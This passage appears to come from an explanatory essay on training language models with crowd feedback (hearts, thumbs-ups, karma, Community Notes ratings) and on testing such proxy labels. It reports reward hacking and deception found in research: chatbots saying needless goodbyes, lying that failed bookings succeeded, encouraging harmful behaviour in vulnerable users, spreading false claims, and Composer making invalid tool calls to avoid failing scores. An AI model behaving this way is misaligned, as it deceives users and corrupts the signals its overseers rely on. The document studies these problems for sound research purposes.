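They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a love reaction (a heart). Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in love reactions. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and love. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on love varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

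| Weight on love | Love reactions per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so it doesn't measure how often users got what they needed. Safety scores also fell for both versions trained on love reactions.

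The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned to predict hearts for farewells, which trained the chatbot to say goodbye. Both love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. With the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said "bye" on every turn when a user typed gibberish.

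These farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. The share of replies with "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points, and if each extra farewell was twice as likely as average to get a heart, together they would raise the total by about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a change of tone. The love-trained replies were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Deleting the unnecessary goodbyes would remove the most obvious fault but leave most of what the training had changed.

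The 28% rise is well supported. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 18.7%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

More hearts also don't mean that more people will stay. A 28% rise from such a low base is only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the link held for changes this small, the odds of a user staying would rise by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues say they treat love reactions only as a practical proxy for satisfaction.

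### Reward up, engagement down

Another Meta project is a clearer example of training that raised a proxy without raising the intended outcome, because the developers measured both. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, and the researchers measured both its breadth (how regularly users engaged during a test) and its depth (how much users engaged, among those who engaged at all).

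The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. The researchers checked each new version with two reward models, one fitted to conversations from real users and the other to conversations from internal testing. They calculated how often each reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's.

For version 12, the user-traffic reward model scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, but the internal model did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth was nearly unchanged (+0.05%). The previous version had raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the user-traffic reward model, producing replies that scored highly but that users didn't find more engaging.

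The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement rose again. But the team based the limit on eight public releases, only one of which failed, so it may not suit another product.

Version 12 became less engaging, but that doesn't necessarily mean its quality fell. The tests don't show whether any version left users better off, because a character that persuaded someone to keep chatting instead of sleeping would also increase engagement depth.

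Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better, but the researchers judged the predictions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

One reason was that thumbs-ups often come late. If the driver asks for help with an appeal, a good chatbot might first ask for the date on the ticket. The driver answers without voting, then gives the finished letter a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on these votes learns to score long answers above clarifying questions, even though the question may have improved the letter. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you or good night, so the signal rewarded flattery much as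 Meta's love reactions rewarded farewells.

A thumbs-up can also reflect earlier turns. If the chatbot solved the driver's problem three messages ago, a mediocre reply now may still get one. The reward model then learns to base its score on signs that the user was already happy instead of on the quality of the latest reply.

The share of replies with a thumbs-up also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, which gives a reward model another way to predict thumbs-ups without judging the reply itself. Suppose the two uses are equally common, and users like 5% of replies in role-play and 1% in image generation. A model that scored replies only by the type of conversation would rank a random liked reply above a random unliked one 67% of the time, counting ties as half. But it would give two replies to the same message the same score, so it couldn't be used to choose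 between them.

For these reasons, and because of version 12, the researchers kept the thumbs-up and continuation predictors only as extra scores for ranking samples. A model writes several replies to the same message, and the best-scored reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Ranking could still favor a reply that adds a flattering farewell, but it can choose only among replies that existing models already write, so it changes the model less than reinforcement learning can. Credit for the topic or earlier turns also matters less, because it is the same for every candidate and can't change their order.

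### Simulated customers and voters

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that competing for an audience led models to make false claims, among other effects. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The audience for each task was 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or news story and chose one.

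One training method taught the models to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. A second method also taught them to predict what the characters thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second method, with the trained model competing against its original version.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Kind of false content | Before training | After training |
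|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

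In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed the number of deaths from at least 78 to 80. The problems appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's social media disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, which is still substantial. Llama's misrepresentation rose 14.0%, but that is about three more pitches out of 1,024 and could easily be chance.

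The paper's abstract also pairs figures from different experiments. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the rises in disinformation and populist language come from Qwen.

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The measures included populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell even though the posts won more votes, so competing for approval doesn't always favour falsehood. But the simulated audience saw only the competing messages, not the original product description or news article, so an invented detail could win votes and the audience was unlikely to notice it was false.

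El and Zou tested one of the results on real people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated customers. This supports using the simulation as a guide to which sales pitches people prefer, but it doesn't show that deception caused the preference. El and Zou didn't run the same check with real voters or social media users.

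Training on actual likes is harder to study. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) built a prototype that rewards a model for writing posts similar to ones that did well on the social network Bluesky. They left a full evaluation for later work and acknowledged that high engagement may come from controversy or manipulation as well as quality.

### Targeting vulnerable users

A model can also learn to treat users differently depending on what each one rewards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. Another copy of Llama simulated the users in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the fourth.

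In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users discussed temptations such as drug use or theft. The chatbot gave safe advice at first, but it learned to encourage the users when they rewarded encouragement.

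The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting "gameable", meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The rest rewarded appropriate advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the 2% and still gave the others good advice.

A model that is trying to maximise approval and can tell the groups apart does best by encouraging only the gameable users, because encouraging everyone would lose votes from the other 98%. How well this works with real people depends on how easily the model can recognise gameable users. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. Encouragement then raises expected approval only if the model is more than 50% sure that the user is gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users.

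The simulation included clear clues about which users were gameable, because another model had written background details implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Targeting still emerged when the researchers didn't tell the model that these users were gullible. A single real conversation may contain much weaker clues, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has far more information about the user.

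Standard tests often missed the change. The trained models frequently scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. A test that averages over typical prompts may include few or none of the conversations that trigger the behaviour.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. In one experiment, safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, but they did little to prevent the behaviour, although they improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

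Williams and colleagues didn't test real users and acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of people give such feedback. The booking experiment needs a weaker assumption, because anyone who can't see that a booking failed may be pleased to hear it succeeded.

### Gains from real use

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to use feedback from real users. It costs little and covers requests that a company might not think to test. A thumbs-down is often informative because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong. Users also have their own aims, which a paid annotator has to guess.

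Meta also saw real gains in engagement. Seven of the eight publicly released versions of its character model did better than the version they were tested against, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. False refusals on user traffic fell from more than 20% to less than 5% over the project. Most people would also consider that an improvement in quality, but the reward came mainly from annotators, so the drop isn't evidence for thumbs-up votes in particular.

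Developers can also train models on reactions that are closer to the outcome users want. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on what programmers do with the model's work. Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor published no margins of error for these changes.

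An edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence of help than one they only like, but it can still contain a bug nobody has found. Composer also learned to exploit the training system. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less.

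Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are waiting for working code, so each failed trick becomes a bug report. The argument is fair for programming, where users can run the code, but it applies much less to the simulated travellers who couldn't see the booking error or to users who enjoyed ChatGPT's praise.

Developers can also learn from users' requests without rewarding the model for responses users like. In one of Nie and colleagues' A/B tests, training on messages people sent to the latest version of the character model raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%, compared with using messages sent to earlier versions. A company could collect parking appeals from real drivers in the same way, then have a lawyer score the letters.

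## How can a crowd signal be tested before it is used as a label?

Suppose a researcher wants to build a persuasion benchmark from karma. They collect 100,000 pairs of ChangeMyView replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same post, and train a reward model to predict which reply got more karma. The benchmark ranks language models by the scores the reward model gives their replies. The researcher can test this plan by measuring actual changes of opinion for a small random sample. The benchmark and its results are invented to illustrate real testing methods.

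### Choosing the outcome

The researcher first has to decide whose opinion should change and for how long. Here, a reply counts as persuasive if it moves people who share the poster's view away from that view, and the change lasts at least a month. For the speed-limit replies, that means testing people who think drivers should choose their own speed.

The result of a test can also depend on the survey question. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) tested notes that Twitter users had written to correct misleading tweets. Readers who saw a note were less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, but the notes had no significant effect on how accurate readers said the tweet was. The researchers suspect that some people accept that a claim is false but still call the tweet accurate because it speaks to a larger truth. If the researchers had asked only about accuracy, they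 would have concluded that the notes didn't work.

### When an early result can replace a later one

Waiting a month for every result is slow, so the researcher would like to use opinions recorded right after reading. Prentice proposed a condition for this kind of substitution in 1989, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) restates. In the benchmark's terms, it is:

P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X)

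A is the reply a person read, X is what the researcher knew about them beforehand, S is their opinion right after reading, and Y is their opinion a month later. The condition holds if knowing A doesn't help you predict Y once you know S and X.

If it holds, the researcher can use an earlier study that followed people for a month to build a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the later outcome from the early one:

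index = expected Y, given S and X

The estimated long-term effect is the average index among people who read the reply minus the average in a control group. People must be randomly assigned to the two groups, and the link between early and later opinions must be the same in both studies.

In the *Levers* experiments, about 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month. An index based on that figure would predict a lasting change of 4 points from an immediate change of 10. If a new model wins agreement through flattery and only 10% of its effect lasts, the index would still predict 4 points when the true figure is 1. Surveying some of the new model's readers again after a month would reveal the error.

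The condition can also fail when something unmeasured affects both the early and the later outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early outcome but worsens the later one.

A surrogate index fitted to the real outcome can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding which customers to target. After the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effects on actual revenue over 18 months. Maximising revenue from the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing policy.

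Karma is a poor surrogate for persuasion, because a bystander's vote isn't a step in changing someone else's mind. A joke and a good argument can both get 12 karma, but the argument would probably change more opinions. Researchers should therefore treat karma as a rough prediction of persuasion and measure how wrong it is.

### Testing pairs of replies

The researcher draws 400 of the 100,000 pairs at random. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps in karma would make the labels look more reliable than they are. Each of the 800 replies goes to 50 new readers who hold the poster's view, so the test needs 40,000 readers. They don't see votes or usernames.

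Even a perfect label would often disagree with the results, because 50 readers give only a rough measurement. If readers' final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured difference between two replies has a standard error of 4 points. If the real differences also have a standard deviation of 4 points, half the variance in the measured differences is noise. A perfect label would then correlate at 0.71 with the measured differences and pick the measured winner in 75% of pairs.

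The researcher also checks how often the reply with more karma was longer, was posted first, or had the more popular conclusion. To measure popularity, the researcher shows a separate group of forum users a one-sentence summary of each reply and asks how much they agree with it.

| The reply with more karma also... | Share of pairs | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed readers' opinions more | 58% | 0.25 |
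| Was longer | 63% | 0.40 |
| Arrived first | 66% | 0.48 |
| Had the more popular conclusion | 70% | 0.59 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for pairs in reverse: r = sin(π × (share − 1/2)). The comparison slightly understates persuasion, because the researcher can measure length exactly but opinion change only with noise. Dividing 0.25 by 0.71 corrects for this and gives 0.35, well below the 0.59 for popularity. A reward model trained on these labels would learn more about what the forum's members already believe than about what changes minds.

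The researcher can also compare pairs of replies with similar length, timing and popularity, or adjust for all three in a regression, as Arena does for style. If the reply with more karma persuades more people in only half of the matched pairs, karma adds no information about persuasiveness beyond those three features.

A panel of language models can't replace this test because its members may agree for the same wrong reason (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*).

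### Correcting a comparison between two models

The benchmark is meant to rank models, and errors on single pairs might cancel out when averaged. To check this, the researcher has models A and B each reply to 10,400 posts and measures opinion change for a random 400 of those posts. The reward model scores all the replies, and the researcher converts its scores into predicted points of opinion change.

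Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for combining the two kinds of data in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) adapted it to comparisons between two systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. Rearranged slightly, their estimate is:

A's lead = measured lead + λ × (predicted lead on the other posts − predicted lead on the measured posts)

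Here λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose the results are:

| A's average lead over B | Points |
|---|---|
| Measured, on the 400 posts | 1.0 |
| Predicted, on the same 400 posts | 3.2 |
| Predicted, on the other 10,000 posts | 3.0 |

On the 400 posts the researcher can check, the reward model predicts a 3.2-point lead for A, more than three times the measured lead of 1.0. Its predicted lead on the rest is slightly smaller, at 3.0 points, which suggests that the 400 posts happened to favour A a little more. The correction therefore lowers the measured lead to 1.0 + (3.0 − 3.2) = 0.8 points with λ = 1, or to 0.9 with λ = 0.5.

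For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the reward model is badly biased, as long as the measured posts are a random sample. The most precise choice is:

λ = Cov(measured difference, predicted difference) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(predicted difference))

n is the number of measured posts and N is the number of others. If the reward model's predictions are unrelated to opinion change, the best λ is zero and the researcher is left with the measured lead.

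When far more posts have proxy scores than direct measurements, the scores reduce the number of direct measurements needed by a share roughly equal to the square of their correlation with the outcome. A correlation of 0.8 would save 64% of the measurements, but 0.25 would save only 6%, or about 24 of the 400 posts. If the researcher still measured all 400, the margin of error would fall only from 0.55 points to 0.54.

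The method also has limits that better scores wouldn't remove. It corrects an average, so the 100,000 training pairs would still have their original labels. It also corrects only towards the expensive measurements. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested it on machine translation, where human judgements were the standard. If the karma researcher used paid ratings of persuasiveness in place of measured opinion change, they would get an unbiased estimate of the average rating, not of opinion change.

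### Testing optimised replies

Passing these tests would support using the reward model on ordinary replies, but not on replies selected for high scores or written by a model trained to get them. The researcher therefore has a model write 64 replies to each of several hundred posts, and compares a random reply with the highest-scoring reply out of 4, out of 16 and out of all 64.

| Reply shown to readers | Average reward score | Opinion change |
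|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 4 points |
| Best of 4 | 1.0 | 5 points |
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 5 points |
| Best of 64 | 2.4 | 3 points |

With about 1,600 readers for each version, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points. In this example, a developer could reasonably use the reward model to choose among four replies, but choosing among 64 would make the replies less persuasive than picking at random. This limit applies only to this model and this kind of selection, much as Meta's limit on reward-model win rates came from one product's releases. A developer who then trained a model on the scores would have to repeat the test on that model's output.

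### Counting the other side's votes

Changing which votes count might produce a better signal. *Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes ranking arguments only by votes from the opposing side. For an argument against the minimum wage, only upvotes from people who support the minimum wage would count. The aim is to stop rewarding people for making arguments to those who already agree with them.

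In the speed-limit example, the courts reply had 41 karma and the traffic reply had 12. If 3 of the upvotes on the courts reply and 7 of those on the traffic reply came from readers who shared the poster's view, counting only those votes would put the traffic reply ahead, which matches the real delta.

The post described a planned test in which participants would submit arguments on school vouchers, immigration or the minimum wage and rate other people's. They would then see separate ratings from supporters, opponents and neutral readers. One commenter objected that most debates have more than two sides. The test would also still rely on ratings, and an opponent can admire an argument without being persuaded by it.

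Community Notes, the system that Twitter launched as Birdwatch and now runs as X, works out people's sides from their past ratings. Contributors write notes on misleading posts, and others rate whether each note is helpful. Wojcik and colleagues describe a model that predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 is helpful and 0 is unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

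μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient the user is. f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant, so their product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and the system uses it as the note's score. In the 2022 version, a note needed at least 0.40 to appear under the post.

Suppose 100 equally lenient people rate two notes, 90 with a viewpoint of −1 and 10 with a viewpoint of +1, and μ is 0.3.

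| | Helpful, larger group | Helpful, smaller group | Helpful, overall | Slant (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Broadly liked note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

Birdwatch's original rule required 84% of ratings to be helpful, so it would have shown the partisan note and hidden the other one. The new score does the opposite. For simplicity, the table leaves out a penalty that pulls the terms towards zero. The penalty is five times as strong on i_n as on the viewpoint terms, so the model fits the ratings with the viewpoint terms as far as it can before using i_n.

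That penalty also makes the score depend on timing, because a note with few ratings has too little data to overcome it. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X for three months. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. On the same posts, 13.1% of AI notes and 18.0% of human notes earned helpful status. But when they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher (0.21 versus 0.18).

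A simpler score takes the lower of the two sides' approval rates. A vague statement could score well because each side reads it in its own way, but *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant link between ambiguity and this score in four datasets. The score still measures approval, however. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Ratings of approval, fairness and bias were strongly correlated, so they may all reflect how much people liked the answer.

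### Accuracy and belief

Notes that pass the Community Notes test tend to be accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 19,042 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. Notes were displayed on 7.0% of the posts Grok rated inaccurate and 1.6% of those it rated accurate, though Grok can be wrong too.

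Many accurate notes never win enough agreement to be displayed. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on participation across languages, cites a report that this happened to 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and concluded that *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design*. So although a high score is good evidence that a note is accurate, a low score is weak evidence that it is inaccurate. A dataset that paired displayed notes with undisplayed ones would label many accurate corrections as "rejected".

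The best evidence on belief comes from Wojcik and colleagues, who randomly showed Twitter users a tweet with or without its note. In a survey of 7,387 people, notes chosen by the new score made readers 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. This is unusually direct support for a crowd signal, because the researchers compared two ways of counting votes by their effect on readers.

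The size of the advantage is less certain. The team used this survey to choose among several scoring methods, so the chosen method may have done well partly by chance. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was 26%, although that survey also included notes that scored too low to appear on Twitter. The later survey didn't retest the 84% rule.

In a randomised test on Twitter itself, seeing a note also made people 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. But someone might decide not to share a post to avoid embarrassment, without changing their mind about it. None of this evidence would validate the same score for the speed-limit replies, because notes correct factual claims and those replies argue about policy.

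### Training models on cross-partisan ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training models on these ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note and combine the predictions into an expected i_n, which would be the reward. They warned that models could learn "helpfulness hacking", writing polished notes that get high ratings without being accurate, or settle into one bland, inoffensive style.

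X now uses a model trained on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues describe a pipeline in which two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained, each draft up to three notes on a post. Another model then picks, from each version's drafts, the one raters are most likely to find helpful. Other models reject weak drafts and delete published notes whose early ratings look poor. In June 2026, this pipeline wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned helpful status, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

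These results show that the pipeline is good at earning helpful ratings, but nearly every stage selects for those ratings. The evaluation measures speed, volume and rating outcomes, not accuracy or readers' beliefs. An independent test could take AI and human notes with equal scores, have fact-checkers judge their accuracy without knowing who wrote them, and measure how each note changes readers' beliefs. If the AI notes were less accurate at the same score, that would suggest helpfulness hacking.

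You can't tell from a training method's name whether it corrects for shared viewpoints. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the phrase "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its signal comes from citations, and all of a paper's citations can come from researchers who already agree with it.

### What the tests cost

The karma researcher's plan needs 40,000 readers for the pairs, another 40,000 for the two models, and about 6,400 for the optimised replies, which is more people than took part in the *Levers* experiments. At $1 per reader, it would cost about $86,000, not counting any follow-up a month later. Checking length and timing first makes sense because the data already exists and the check costs almost nothing. If karma follows arrival time very closely, the researcher can drop karma before paying any readers.

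It would be wrong to collect some direct outcomes, for example by giving randomly chosen patients bad medical advice to see whether a thumbs-up predicts who gets worse. To protect participants, Wojcik and colleagues told them afterwards where the notes came from and showed the control group the notes they had missed. They also left out tweets that might cause harm, so their surveys can't show how well notes work on the most dangerous posts.

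A researcher who can't collect direct outcomes can publish the benchmark under a narrower name. "Predicted ChangeMyView karma" would be accurate and would discourage developers from assuming that a higher-scoring model changes more minds.
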